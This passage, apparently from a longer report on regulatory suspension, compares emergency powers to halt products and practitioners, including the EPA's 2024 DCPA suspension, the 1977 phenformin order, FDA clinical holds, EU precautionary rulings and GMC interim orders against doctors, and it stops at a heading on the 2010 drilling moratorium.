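In August 2024 the EPA issued an emergency suspension of DCPA, a weedkiller sold as Dacthal and used on crops such as broccoli, kale and onions. It was the first such action in almost 40 years, according to the EPA (2024). The previous emergency suspension, in October 1986, was of another weedkiller, dinoseb, and a federal appeals court later disagreed with the EPA about it, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *EPA's First Emergency Suspension in Nearly 40 Years Targets Pesticides Containing DCPA* (2024).

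By 1999, the EPA had seen signs that DCPA affected the thyroid gland in rats. In 2013 it ordered the only registered maker, AMVAC Chemical Corporation, to supply several studies, including one on thyroid hormones in developing animals. AMVAC sent a preliminary report in May 2021. In April 2022 the EPA moved to suspend the registration of AMVAC's manufacturing product under a separate power that applies when a maker fails to supply required data. The full study arrived that August, nine years after the EPA had demanded it, and growers could use DCPA throughout that time.

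In the study, hormone levels fell in rat fetuses whose mothers received 1 milligram of DCPA per kilogram of body weight a day. The mothers showed no thyroid harm at ten times that dose. In people, such disturbances before birth can cause low birth weight, lower IQ and lasting damage to motor skills. A pregnant worker would notice nothing, and years later probably nobody would connect her child's difficulties with a pesticide. A regulator that waited for reports of injuries might therefore never have received any.

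To judge the risk to people, the EPA took the highest dose that had no effect on the rat fetuses, 0.1 milligrams per kilogram a day, and divided it by the exposure it estimated for each kind of work. It wanted a result of at least 100, to allow for differences between rats and humans and among humans. Even with the best available protective equipment, the results for 37 of the 39 DCPA handling tasks were below 100. The lowest was 0.065, which implies a daily exposure of about 1.5 milligrams per kilogram, more than the dose that disturbed hormones in the rats. The label let workers back into treated fields after 12 hours, but for most field tasks the EPA still saw a risk after 30 days.

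For each crop, the EPA weighed these risks against the cost to growers. Growers of bok choy, collards and kale could lose up to 20% of their gross revenue. Broccoli growers who could hire people to weed by hand would lose about 1%, and those who could not might lose 9%. The agency expected almost no effect on consumers, since other countries also sell these vegetables.

AMVAC said in April 2024 that it had stopped selling DCPA until the EPA approved safer instructions for use. The EPA could neither enforce that promise nor check it. Growers also still had an unknown amount of the product, which they could lawfully use. The emergency order therefore banned all use as well as sale, and allowed people to move existing stocks only if they were returning them to AMVAC.

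The EPA's timetable is hard to defend if the danger was so urgent, and it weakens the claim that there was no time for a hearing. The agency had the study in August 2022 and an exposure assessment in May 2023, then spent about a year discussing restrictions with AMVAC. A four-month suspension hearing would have fitted into that year, and the EPA could have stopped the use of DCPA earlier and on tested evidence. The delay does not mean that DCPA was safe, and pregnant workers were still at risk in August 2024.

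AMVAC asked the EPA to cancel its remaining registrations, so the evidence was not tested at a cancellation hearing. The agency's *Dimethyl Tetrachloroterephthalate (DCPA); Final Cancellation Order for Pesticide Registrations* (2024) took effect on 23 October, 78 days after the suspension.

### Phenformin and the doctors who wanted to keep it

US law on approved medicines also uses the phrase "imminent hazard", but only a cabinet member can suspend a medicine on that ground. In 1977 this was Joseph Califano, the Secretary of Health, Education and Welfare, who could not delegate the decision. He became the first secretary to use the power when he suspended phenformin, a pill that controlled blood sugar in some adults with diabetes. The drug could cause lactic acidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood that killed about half of the patients who developed it.

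In October 1976, a committee of outside advisers to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had unanimously recommended withdrawing phenformin. A consumer group petitioned for immediate suspension in April 1977, and the FDA held a public hearing in May. In July, Califano ordered general sales to end within 90 days. Seven doctors and six of their patients asked a judge to stop him, but the District Court for the District of Columbia ruled against them in *Forsham v. Califano* (1977).

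The FDA estimated that phenformin killed between 0.125 and 2 of every 1,000 users a year. The higher figure is sixteen times the lower one, so a regulator who had to establish the true rate could not yet have acted. But even the lower figure was five times the death rate of other widely used drugs known to kill some patients when properly used. The estimate amounted to four to 60 deaths a month, and ordinary withdrawal proceedings were likely to take another six to twelve months. Even at the lowest rate, more patients would have died while the FDA waited for a better estimate.

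Califano considered how severe the harm would be during the ordinary withdrawal procedure, how likely it was, what would happen to patients who lost the drug, whether the procedure would probably end in withdrawal, and whether anything else could protect the public. The court accepted these five factors and adopted the D.C. Circuit's view that an imminent hazard need not be a crisis.

A useful additional test is whether the product is likely to be withdrawn in the end. A suspension does the most unnecessary damage when the product later returns unchanged, so an official who expects this should need a stronger reason to suspend.

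The doctors argued that much of the data was old, so the danger could not be imminent. The court disagreed because the FDA said a new analysis after the May hearing had shown how large the risk was. The doctors also argued that stronger warnings on the label might reduce the deaths, but the court found it reasonable for Califano to conclude that new labels would not change prescribing fast enough. The court did not decide whether the FDA's death estimates were right.

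If patients had kept taking phenformin at the same rate during the 90 days before the suspension took effect, between 12 and 180 would have died, based on the FDA's figures. The real number was probably lower because patients were moving to other treatments. Califano accepted some continued risk so that patients could change treatment in an orderly way, and he planned a restricted supply for the few who needed phenformin. The doctors argued that this was an unlawful half-measure, but the court held that a power to suspend immediately includes the power to suspend gradually.

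### The clinical hold, step by step

The FDA has a much more routine power over medicines that are still in human trials. The company or researcher responsible for a trial, called the sponsor, must apply to the FDA before giving an experimental drug to anyone. The trial may begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also impose a hold on a trial already under way.

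The grounds for a hold depend on the stage of the trial. The FDA may put a first-stage trial, which usually tests safety in a small number of people, on hold if it would expose them to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury. It may also do so if the researchers are unqualified, if the information they receive about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete, or if the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks. It can also hold a trial for a life-threatening disease that excludes patients of one sex merely because they could have children. The FDA can hold later trials on any of these grounds, or because the design clearly cannot answer the question the trial is meant to answer.

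The FDA tries to resolve the problem with the sponsor before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The director of the FDA division reviewing the drug, or someone acting for the director, can give the order by telephone. The order identifies the studies it covers and briefly gives the reason for the hold. The FDA must send the sponsor a full written explanation within 30 days.

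If the FDA puts a hold on a proposed trial, nobody may receive the drug. For a running trial, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Clinical holds and requests for modification* bars the sponsor from recruiting new patients and requires patients already taking part to come off the drug, unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety. The FDA can also impose a partial hold, for example by allowing low doses but forbidding higher ones, so that part of the research continues while the sponsor investigates the problem.

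To get a hold lifted, the sponsor must send the FDA a written request and a "complete response" addressing every problem identified in the hold order. The FDA then has 30 calendar days to reply in writing, and must give reasons for lifting the hold or keeping it in place. If the FDA misses the deadline, the trial still cannot resume, whereas a new trial can start if the agency does not object.

A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can argue its case to the reviewing officials and ask the FDA to bring in outside experts. The Code of Federal Regulations also provides an ombudsman for procedural disputes. These steps all take place within the FDA, which ordered the hold, and the sponsor has no right to a trial-like hearing first. If all the studies of a drug stay on hold for a year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and may terminate it after five years of inactivity.

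A sponsor that concludes its drug presents an unreasonable and significant risk must itself end the studies concerned as soon as possible, and no later than five working days after deciding that they should end. It must also tell the FDA and the researchers.

Holds are a common part of drug development. Larissa Lapteva and Anne Pariser, then FDA officials, reported in *Investigational New Drug Applications* (2016) that the FDA's main drug-review centre put about 9% of roughly 1,400 new applications on hold over one year. The agency does not normally reveal even that an application exists, unless that is already public. This protects trade secrets but makes it hard for outsiders to find out how quickly the FDA lifts holds and whether they last longer than they need to.

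### What changes when the maker must show safety

An emergency pesticide suspension and a clinical hold differ most clearly when there is no good evidence either way. The EPA must have evidence of an imminent hazard before it can declare one, but the FDA can put a trial on hold solely because the sponsor has not supplied enough information to judge the risk.

Who has to produce the safety evidence affects whether anyone produces it at all. Suppose a product will earn its maker $100 million over its remaining life, and a $5 million safety study has a 30% chance of revealing a danger that would end sales. If the regulator has to find the danger, the maker earns $100 million without a study. Commissioning one would reduce its expected earnings to $65 million (a 70% chance of keeping the $100 million, minus the cost of the study). If the product cannot be sold without the study, the maker will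 pay for it, because it can expect $65 million with the study and nothing without it.

The DCPA case shows that putting the legal burden on the maker may not be enough, since AMVAC kept selling the product through the nine-year wait for the study. The burden only works in practice if missing a data deadline stops sales. The EPA would have done better to include in its original demand a date after which sales would stop automatically, with extensions for a maker that could show real progress.

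Putting the whole burden of proof on the maker in every case has drawbacks. Nobody can prove that a product will never hurt anyone, so a hostile regulator could always ask for one more study. Large companies can also afford studies that small ones cannot. The D.C. Circuit's approach partly addresses these problems by requiring the EPA to present some evidence of danger before the maker must answer it.

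Stopping a product only because information about it is missing is easiest to justify before the product reaches the public. The maker has known from the start that it needs permission, and fewer people depend on the product at that stage, although a patient with no other treatment may depend on a trial. Stopping a product that millions of people already use also harms those users. For such products, a deadline for supplying the information, followed by a gradual or partial suspension, is usually a better first step than an immediate stop.

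### Precaution in European law

The European Union's precautionary principle became prominent with its ban on British beef. On 20 March 1996, the UK government announced that its scientific advisers had identified ten unusual cases of Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, a fatal brain disease, in young people. The advisers thought the most likely explanation was exposure to cattle with bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or "mad cow disease", but nobody had proved it. A week later the European Commission, the EU's executive, banned exports of British cattle and beef to all other countries.

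The UK challenged the ban, arguing among other things that its own controls already dealt with the danger and that a worldwide export ban was excessive. In *United Kingdom v Commission* (1998), the European Court of Justice upheld the ban, holding that EU institutions could protect people without waiting until the reality and seriousness of a risk were fully apparent. The Court took into account that the ban was an emergency measure and that the Commission had promised to review it as knowledge improved.

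The EU eased the temporary ban in August 1999 by allowing exports of some boneless beef under strict conditions, but it ended the remaining special restrictions only in 2006. France refused to reopen its market in 1999 because its own food safety agency still had doubts, and the Court ruled against it in 2001. The ruling meant that a country could not keep its own precautionary ban once the EU had set common conditions for safe trade.

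The courts also had to decide how much evidence a ban needed. *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), case T-13/99, concerned virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. Governments feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass that resistance to bacteria in people, which would make related human medicines useless. In 1998 the EU's committee on animal nutrition concluded that the evidence showed no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the alarm. National ministers in the EU Council still banned virginiamycin as a growth promoter.

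The Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban but set limits for future ones. A regulator may not act on a purely hypothetical risk or on conjecture that nobody has checked scientifically. It must first obtain a risk assessment from independent and well-qualified experts, based on the best scientific data available. Ministers may reject their experts' conclusion, but they must give reasons of comparable scientific quality. The ministers in this case had relied on parts of the committee's analysis and on reports by other scientific bodies, and the court thought that was enough.

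Almost any serious concern about a product could meet the threshold of "more than a hypothesis". The duty to obtain an expert assessment and answer it in detail does more than this threshold to prevent arbitrary bans, because judges can check whether a regulator has met this duty even when they cannot judge the science.

Article 7 of the EU's general food law, adopted in the same year as the *Pfizer* judgment, put the principle into a statute. Authorities must first assess the available information and identify a possible harmful effect on health. If scientific uncertainty remains, they may take provisional measures while they seek more information. The measures must be proportionate and restrict trade no more than necessary for the chosen level of protection. Authorities must review them within a reasonable time, which depends on the risk and the further research needed. Article 7 sets no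 maximum period, so a provisional measure can stay in force for as long as the uncertainty remains.

### Bees and the limits of precaution

Applying the precautionary principle to neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides, met well-funded opposition. In January 2013, the European Food Safety Authority reported that three of them posed high risks to honeybees in some uses. It could not complete its assessment of other uses because data were missing. The European Commission then banned the three from most crops that attract bees, with exceptions such as use in greenhouses.

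Bayer and Syngenta, which made the chemicals, sued, and the General Court ruled against them in May 2018. It said the Commission had to show that the chemicals no longer met the conditions for approval, but could do this with new knowledge that undermined the earlier finding of safety. Bayer appealed and lost in *Bayer CropScience v Commission* (2021), case C-499/18 P. The Court of Justice held that the Commission did not have to postpone a precautionary measure merely because studies under way might later cast doubt on the existing data. Otherwise, a company could delay any restriction by starting another study.

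On the day that Bayer and Syngenta lost, BASF largely won a similar case over fipronil, another insecticide that the Commission had restricted in 2013 to protect bees. The General Court annulled those restrictions because the Commission had not assessed what they would cost. The Commission had done some analysis of this kind for the neonicotinoids, and the court accepted it. A regulator with a credible concern can therefore still lose on proportionality if it has ignored the consequences of its order.

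### The risks of stopping

Cass Sunstein, an American law professor, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the precautionary principle gives no guidance if people take it seriously, because stopping an activity can be risky as well as allowing it. Farmers may replace a banned pesticide with a worse one, and patients may die while a medicine is delayed. If any possible harm is a reason for precaution, the principle forbids both the activity and the ban. Sunstein thinks the principle seems workable only because people notice some dangers and overlook others. They pay most attention to risks that are new, vivid or easy to recall, and tend to fear losses more than they value equal gains.

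Japan's closure of its nuclear power stations after the 2011 Fukushima accident supports his point. *The Unintended Effects from Halting Nuclear Power Production* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2021) found that the switch to fossil fuels raised electricity prices, so people used less energy and more of them died in very cold weather. These deaths were less visible than a nuclear accident would have been. The vaccine pauses of 2021 raised a similar concern about harm from going without a product.

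Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein's target is an extreme version that few regulators apply. The Commission's 2000 guidance calls for examining the benefits and costs of both acting and not acting. Philosophers have tried to make the principle more precise. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), Stephen Gardiner proposes using it only when decision-makers have no reliable probabilities, some possible outcomes are unacceptable, and decision-makers care relatively little about the gains they give up by choosing the safest option. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel proposes a consistency test under which a version of the principle that recommends a measure must not also count against it because of its side effects.

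Sunstein himself accepts a narrower rule. Where a catastrophe is possible and nobody can assign it a probability, he thinks it can be sensible to guard against the worst outcome, as long as people consider what the precautions will cost and what new dangers they bring. The two sides therefore disagree less than their books' titles suggest. Both would reject a regulator that looked only at a product's dangers, and both could accept Califano's phenformin order, in which he considered what would happen to patients who lost the drug.

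They still disagree about what to do when the evidence on both sides is poor. Gardiner's conditions help least there, because people who disagree about a suspension will often disagree about whether the lost benefits matter. A company can also easily inflate its own estimates of the lost benefits, since it knows more than the regulator about its customers. The most practical response is for the regulator to publish its estimates of the harm from stopping and the harm from continuing together, and to revise both when it reviews the order. For DCPA, the EPA published an estimate of the harm from stopping, including the cost per acre of broccoli.

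### The thresholds compared

| Power | Trigger | Standard of proof | Burden | Duration | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary US pesticide suspension | Serious harm likely during cancellation proceedings | Substantial likelihood of harm, backed by substantial evidence | EPA presents initial evidence; maker must then show safety | Until cancellation proceedings end | Hearing before the suspension if the maker requests one within five days, then the courts |
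| Emergency US pesticide suspension | Serious harm likely before a suspension hearing could end | Substantial likelihood, on an even more preliminary assessment | Same as for an ordinary suspension | Expires after 90 days unless EPA gives notice of cancellation | Expedited hearing afterwards; immediate access to a district court |
| Suspension of an approved US medicine | Imminent hazard to public health | Rational basis in the evidence, even if experts disagree | Secretary must justify the order; challengers must show it was arbitrary | While withdrawal proceedings run | Expedited hearing afterwards, and the courts |
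| US clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, too little information to assess risk, or another listed defect | FDA's judgement; no proof of harm needed | Sponsor must correct the defect or satisfy FDA | Until FDA lifts it | FDA reply within 30 days of a complete response; appeal within the agency |
| EU food law, Article 7 | Possible harm to health, with scientific uncertainty remaining | More than a hypothesis, using the best available science | Authority must show a scientific basis and proportionality | Provisional, with no fixed limit | Reassessment within a reasonable time, and the courts |

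## Doctors and other professionals since 1980: interim orders and incapacity

Regulators also suspend people, who can become dangerous through illness as well as misconduct. British medical law has treated illness and misconduct differently since 1980, and has given tribunals a growing power to restrict doctors before anyone has decided whether they did anything wrong.

### Separating illness from misconduct

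Until 1980 the General Medical Council (GMC) could act against a doctor only after a criminal conviction or for serious professional misconduct, so it could do nothing about a surgeon with early dementia who had broken no rule. In 1975 a committee of inquiry chaired by Alec Merrison recommended that the GMC should be able to restrict doctors whose health made them unfit to practise, without accusing them of anything. Parliament passed the law in 1978, and the new health procedures began in 1980.

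Under these procedures, medical examiners assessed the sick doctor. If the doctor agreed to treatment and supervision, the case usually went no further. If not, a Health Committee could impose conditions or suspend the doctor, but it could not strike anyone off. This was fairer to sick doctors and also practical, because doctors are more willing to report a sick colleague when the report will lead to treatment rather than disgrace.

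But many cases involve both illness and misconduct, such as when an addicted doctor steals drugs. By 2000 the *Medical Act 1983* provided for separate committees on conduct, performance and health, so the GMC had to choose a route before it fully understood the problem. Since 2004 one kind of tribunal has dealt with all three, and asks whether a doctor's fitness to practise is impaired for any reason. Sick doctors are still protected, because a case that relates solely to health never ends in striking off and rarely needs a tribunal, according to the GMC's *Concerns about fitness to practise* (2026).

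The power to suspend doctors during an investigation expanded in 2000. Until then, the committee that screened complaints could order an interim suspension only when it sent a case on for a full hearing. In January 2000 a jury convicted Harold Shipman, a family doctor, of murdering 15 patients. He was still on the medical register more than 16 months after his arrest. That August, a new Interim Orders Committee gained the power to restrict a doctor at any stage of a case, in the public interest as well as for safety. Interim orders tribunals, which sit separately from the General Medical Council's investigators, now make these decisions.

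### What a tribunal may order under section 41A

Under section 41A of the *Medical Act 1983*, a tribunal may make an interim order if it is satisfied that the order is necessary to protect the public, is otherwise in the public interest, or is in the doctor's own interests. The last ground can apply, for example, when a doctor does not recognise the effects of an illness.

The public interest ground is the most open to dispute. The General Medical Council tells its staff that a doctor who poses no immediate risk to patients may still need an interim order to preserve public confidence in the profession, for example after a serious criminal charge unrelated to medicine. A doctor's livelihood then depends partly on how the public might react to an unproven accusation. Courts have set some limits. In *Shiekh, Regina (on the application of) v General Dental Council*, the High Court held that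 an allegation of false travel claims was not enough to justify suspending a dentist.

The tribunal can suspend the doctor or impose conditions, such as supervision or a ban on certain procedures. Under the GMC's guidance, conditions must address the risk, be realistic for the doctor to follow, and be specific enough to check. If no conditions meet these tests, suspension may be proportionate. The tribunal that suspended Dr Patterson over his posts about vaccines could not devise conditions that would address the risks it saw. According to 11KBW, the High Court treated that choice as a matter for the tribunal's expertise.

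Before making any order, the tribunal must give the doctor an opportunity to appear and be heard, which John Barchi, the racehorse trainer, did not get before his suspension. The disadvantage is delay. Dentists have a similar system, and in 2025 their cases took an average of 19 working days from referral to a first interim orders hearing, up from 16 the year before, according to the General Dental Council's *GDC publishes most detailed FtP report* (2026). That is nearly four weeks, a long time to leave a dangerous person at work. An employer can exclude someone the same day, but a practitioner who is self-employed or works in several places may have no single employer to do so.

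An interim order can last up to 18 months. A tribunal must review it within six months, and then at least every six months. The doctor can ask for another review three months after the last one, and new evidence can prompt a review at any time. At a review, the tribunal may end the order, change its conditions, replace a suspension with conditions, or replace conditions with a suspension. To extend the order beyond its original period, the GMC must apply to a court, which in England and Wales is the High Court. The court may grant any number of extensions, each lasting up to 12 months.

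### *GMC v Hiew* and the question of truth

The Court of Appeal explained how judges should handle these requests in *General Medical Council v Hiew* (2007). A judge does not decide whether the allegations are true. The question is whether the allegations, and the evidence for them, justify keeping the order in force. The court weighs:

- how grave the allegations are
- the nature of the evidence
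- how serious the risk of harm to patients is
- why the case has not finished
- how much a longer order would harm the doctor

In *General Medical Council v Madu* (2012), the High Court judge noted that the GMC must show on the balance of probabilities that an extension is justified. This ordinary civil standard applies to the need for the order, not to the allegation. If there is a 20% chance that an anaesthetist has been assaulting sedated patients, the allegation is probably false, but an order is probably still necessary because the risk of further assaults is too high to accept.

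The rule avoids trying the case twice and stops a court from reaching a verdict on incomplete evidence. Its weakness is that a false but grave allegation can keep a doctor out of work for longer than a true but minor one. The main protection against this is the judge's scrutiny of the evidence. A doctor challenging the original reasons for a suspension should seek judicial review, according to Inner Temple Library's *General Medical Council v. Hiew* (2007). Section 41A also lets the court end a suspension early.

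The judge hears no witnesses to the alleged events, so much depends on how honestly the regulator describes them. In a 2021 case involving Dr Helen Webberley, the High Court stressed that regulators must be candid in their written evidence. It also told them to ensure that overrunning hearings resume within a reasonable time (Carson 2022, *Duty of candour when applying to the Court*).

Courts grant the great majority of applications to extend interim orders, but a judge in two nursing cases said that deciding them was no "tick box exercise", according to Fieldfisher's *Extending interim orders*. In 2014 the High Court refused to extend conditions on a doctor accused of raping a vulnerable patient, which he denied, because the General Medical Council (GMC) had not addressed the factors in *Hiew*, according to Kingsley Napley's *Case Update* (2014). The GMC lost again in 2025, after police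 had closed a sexual offence investigation without action and the GMC's own inquiry had made little progress. That account comes from *Andrew Hockton wins case against the GMC in the Administrative Court* (2025), by Serjeants' Inn Chambers, where the doctor's barrister practises.

Repeated extensions can go badly, as the case of Dr Plavelil George shows. A committee suspended him in March 2003 over concerns about his clinical work, and the court extended the suspension eight times. He repeatedly failed to cooperate with assessments. The GMC then based part of its case on his refusal to have a medical examination, wrongly believing that its assessment team had required one. In March 2008 a panel ruled that it had no power to hear the case.

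After five years, nobody had decided whether George, a doctor, was fit to practise. In the High Court's *General Medical Council, R (on the application of) v George* (2008), the judge said the history did the General Medical Council (GMC) no great credit, but he extended the suspension by six months because the concerns about patients remained. The GMC had asked for 12 months. The High Court's *General Medical Council v George* records that the GMC later sought another extension.

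The GMC's panel kept George suspended partly on the grounds that his knowledge and skills might have faded since he last worked. The worry was reasonable, but the suspension had helped cause it. A regulator can reduce this problem by allowing supervised work or retraining where that is safe, and by treating each extension as a reason to finish the investigation faster.

### Summary suspension in the United States

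American states license doctors, and in an emergency many let a medical board suspend a licence before a full hearing, much as New York's administrative law does. Boards call this summary suspension. The details vary by state. California's rules are a useful comparison with section 41A because their test for suspension is closer to a test of whether the accusation is true.

Under section 11529 of California's Government Code, the medical board asks an administrative law judge for an interim order. To grant it, the judge must find a reasonable probability that the board will win the underlying case, and that the likely injury to the public without an order outweighs the likely injury to the doctor. In an emergency the judge can act without first notifying the doctor, but must then hold a hearing within 20 days. An interim order lapses if the board does not file formal charges within 30 days.

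That deadline would have ended Dr George's suspension unless the regulator had quickly decided what it was accusing him of. But gathering patients' records and expert opinions can take months, so the deadline may force a board with a worrying but incomplete case to leave the doctor at work. The English system accepts weaker early evidence and allows longer orders. A regulator could combine the advantages of both systems by acting on early evidence for a short period and requiring a stronger case for each extension.

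### Lawyers: disability without discipline

The American Bar Association, the main national organisation of US lawyers, publishes model disciplinary rules that state courts can adopt or change. Its rule on interim suspension requires sufficient evidence that a lawyer has broken the professional rules, or is incapacitated, and "poses a substantial threat of serious harm to the public". Disciplinary counsel, who acts as prosecutor, sends the evidence to the court and must make a reasonable attempt to notify the lawyer. The court can then suspend the lawyer immediately. It can also appoint someone to look after the lawyer's clients, who might otherwise miss a deadline or lose access to their money.

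A separate model rule lets the court place a lawyer on "disability inactive status". The lawyer cannot practise, even though the court has not found any misconduct. To return, the lawyer must show that the disability has ended and that they are fit to practise. The court can order a medical examination.

The model rules also cover lawyers who say they are too ill to defend themselves against a disciplinary charge. The court moves such a lawyer to inactive status and postpones the case. This protects sick lawyers from an unfair hearing and stops lawyers from representing clients while claiming to be too ill to answer charges. The case can resume if the lawyer recovers.

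### Pilots and the medical certificate

US aviation law separates capacity from competence even more clearly. An airline pilot holds a pilot certificate, which shows that the pilot knows how to fly, and a medical certificate, which shows that the pilot is currently healthy enough to do it. A pilot who develops epilepsy loses the medical certificate but keeps the pilot certificate. If an airline captain is 40 or over, the medical certificate is valid for that work for only six months, so the captain has to keep producing evidence of fitness without any official needing to prove illness.

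Between examinations, pilots must ground themselves if they know, or have reason to know, of a condition that would prevent them from meeting the medical standard. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also suspend a pilot's medical certificate solely because the pilot failed to supply medical information the agency requested, just as missing information can be enough for a clinical hold.

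A pilot can appeal to the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency. The appeal normally keeps the certificate in force, but not if the FAA declares an emergency. In that case, the pilot has 48 hours to ask the board to review the emergency declaration. The board must answer within five days and decide the whole appeal within 60. The 60-day limit is shorter than the 90 days the Supreme Court accepted for the banker in *FDIC v. Mallen*.

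A pilot who cannot meet the normal medical standard may still return to flying under a "special issuance" if they show that they can do so safely. The FAA can limit how long this permission lasts and require further tests. For example, a pilot who has recovered from a heart attack might return after passing cardiac tests and then have to repeat them at intervals.

People who expect to lose months of income if they report an illness have a reason to hide it, even if nobody would blame them for being ill. William Hoffman and colleagues surveyed 3,765 US pilots for a study published in 2022, and 56% said they had avoided or altered their medical care for fear of losing their certificate. Pilots with strong views may have been more likely to answer, so the true share could be lower.

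In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. French investigators found that doctors had judged him unfit to work, but neither he nor they had told the airline or the aviation authority. The investigators said he probably kept silent partly because he feared losing his right to fly and the income that went with it. Paying people who report an illness and quickly reviewing whether they can return to work would therefore improve safety as well as fairness.

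### How often tribunals suspend doctors, and how the cases end

Interim orders tribunals dealt with 350 new cases in 2025, according to the General Medical Council. They suspended the doctor in 55, imposed conditions in 229 and made no order in 66. Of the 1,845 cases from 2020 to 2025, 13% ended in suspension, 68% in conditions and 19% in no order.

Tribunals therefore choose conditions about five times as often as suspension, and refuse an order in about a fifth of cases. Some refusals are to be expected. GMC staff must refer a case if an order *may* be needed, while the tribunal must be satisfied that one *is* needed, so the refusal rate does not mean that the GMC refers too many people.

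There appears to be no published average for the length of these orders, but the length of investigations gives some idea. The MDU, an organisation that defends doctors, said in its response to the GMC's 2024/25 performance review that cases were taking close to two years and that 180 had been open for at least three. An order made at the start of a two-year case would expire six months before the case ended unless a court extended it.

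The share of doctors under interim orders who end up without a sanction also appears to be unpublished. The nearest figures cover all investigations. In 2025, GMC case examiners closed 309 of 679 cases (46%) with no action. In 34 (21%) of the 160 cases that reached a full tribunal, the tribunal found that the doctor's fitness to practise was not impaired, although it gave 11 of those doctors a warning. Doctors under interim orders usually face more serious allegations, so neither percentage is a reliable estimate for them.

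The missing figure, the share of suspended doctors who are later cleared, would not show how many suspensions were mistaken, because a tribunal can be right to act on an allegation that later proves false. But if 90% of suspended doctors were later cleared, or if one kind of allegation was almost never proved, tribunals would have good reason to change how they treat early evidence. The GMC could check for such patterns by matching each interim order to the final result of the case.

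### Suicide and distress during investigations

In 2014 the General Medical Council (GMC) published an internal review by Sarndrah Horsfall, *Doctors who commit suicide while under GMC fitness to practise investigation*. The review examined case files and gathered the views of staff and outside organisations. It found that 114 doctors had died while under investigation between 2005 and 2013, 28 of them by suicide or suspected suicide. Many of the 28 had a mental illness or an addiction, and some also faced the end of a marriage, money troubles or a police inquiry.

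The review could not show how many of these deaths the investigations caused, because it did not compare the doctors with similar doctors who were not under investigation. Illness can lead both to an investigation and to suicide. The 28 deaths also do not measure the effect of interim orders, since most investigations do not involve one. The findings were still strong enough to justify changing how the GMC treated doctors under investigation, and Horsfall recommended giving them more support and treating them as innocent until proven guilty.

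In a larger study, Tom Bourne and colleagues (2015) surveyed 7,926 UK doctors and found moderate or severe depression in 17% of those with a current or recent complaint and 26% of those referred to the GMC. Doctors with a current or recent complaint were about twice as likely to report thoughts of suicide or self-harm as doctors who had never had one. Only about 8% of invited doctors completed the survey, and it recorded complaints and distress at the same time, so it cannot prove that the complaints caused the distress.

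Notice of a hearing can itself cause a crisis. In April 2018 police told the GMC that a 15-year-old patient had accused a consultant anaesthetist of sexual assault. Inner Temple Library's *Does the Regulator Owe a Doctor a Duty of Care?* (2025) reports that he learned on 2 May that he was under investigation and that his case would go to an interim orders hearing. He then took his own life. The GMC now tries to telephone doctors before sending the formal letter, and it can pause an investigation while a sick doctor gets treatment, once safeguards are in place. These changes cost little and do not expose patients to more risk.

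### Is suspension a neutral act?

English employers often tell staff that suspension is a "neutral act", meaning that the employer has not decided whether the employee did anything wrong. Employees hear it as a claim that suspension does them no harm, which is untrue.

Judges have been sceptical of calling suspension a "neutral act". In *Gogay v Hertfordshire County Council* (2000), the Court of Appeal upheld damages for a care worker who became depressed after the council suspended her over a child's ambiguous remarks. The council had not considered whether the remarks amounted to an allegation, or whether it could move her to other work. In *Mezey v South West London and St George's Mental Health NHS Trust* (2007), Lord Justice Sedley said that suspending a consultant psychiatrist was "not a neutral act" and cast a shadow over her competence.

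The courts addressed this dispute in *Agoreyo v Lambeth* (2019). Simone Agoreyo taught five- and six-year-olds at a London primary school. In December 2012, about five weeks after she started, the school suspended her over claims that she had used unreasonable force on two pupils with difficult behaviour. Its letter described the suspension as neutral. She resigned that day and later sued, arguing that the suspension had destroyed the trust between her and her employer.

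The High Court ruled for her in 2017, calling the suspension a knee-jerk reaction and rejecting the idea that it was neutral for a teacher. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision and did not find it helpful to debate whether suspension is neutral. It held that an employer needs "reasonable and proper cause" to suspend, and that the trial judge was entitled to find that the school had such cause, given the allegations and its duty to protect the children.

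The Court of Appeal asked the better question, because a suspension can be both harmful and justified. But employers should not take its decision as permission to keep calling suspension neutral, because an employer who believes that has no reason to look for an alternative, such as a different class or a second adult in the room. Once employers admit that suspension does harm, they will have to explain why nothing milder would work.

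Suspension does less harm to a doctor who is still paid. Employers usually pay people they suspend, but a regulator that suspends a doctor pays nothing. In *North West Anglia NHS Foundation Trust v Gregg* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that a hospital could not stop paying a consultant merely because a tribunal had suspended him on an interim basis, since nothing in his contract allowed it. Self-employed doctors have no employer who must keep paying them.

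Conditions can also leave a doctor without work. When the GMC sought to extend the conditions on Dr Anthony Madu in 2012, he told the High Court that he had lived on about £60 a week in benefits from December 2010 until he found a five-week hospital post. He blamed what the GMC had told hospitals about him. The judge replied that the conditions did not prevent him from working and that his failure to attend an interview had helped to delay the case. Both points may be right, but a hospital with several applicants can easily choose one who is not under investigation.

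### What a professional can lose that software cannot

A suspended professional can lose income, reputation and health, and may be too old to rebuild a career afterwards. Dr George was 60 when his suspension began, and the judge accepted that he would find it increasingly difficult to get a permanent post. These harms are the main reasons for giving professionals a hearing before an interim order and regular reviews after it. A software product has no livelihood or family to support, and its developer can store it for five years and restart it with the same abilities. The people who own, build or rely on the product can still suffer from a suspension, so they need a fair procedure too, but much of their loss is financial and compensation could cover it.

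A regulator can sensibly set a date for a new medical assessment of a sick surgeon, who may recover with rest and treatment. Faulty software does not recover with time, so the conditions for its return have to require a repair or new evidence that the suspected fault was never there.

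## Aircraft, drilling and vaccines, 2010 to 2021: what large halts cost and prevented

Between 2010 and 2021, governments stopped deepwater drilling in the Gulf of Mexico, grounded two Boeing airliner models and paused two Covid-19 vaccines, each time before anyone fully understood the danger. These halts cost far more than suspending one doctor. Economists, accident investigators and pollsters have since studied their effects.

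### The 2010 drilling moratorium

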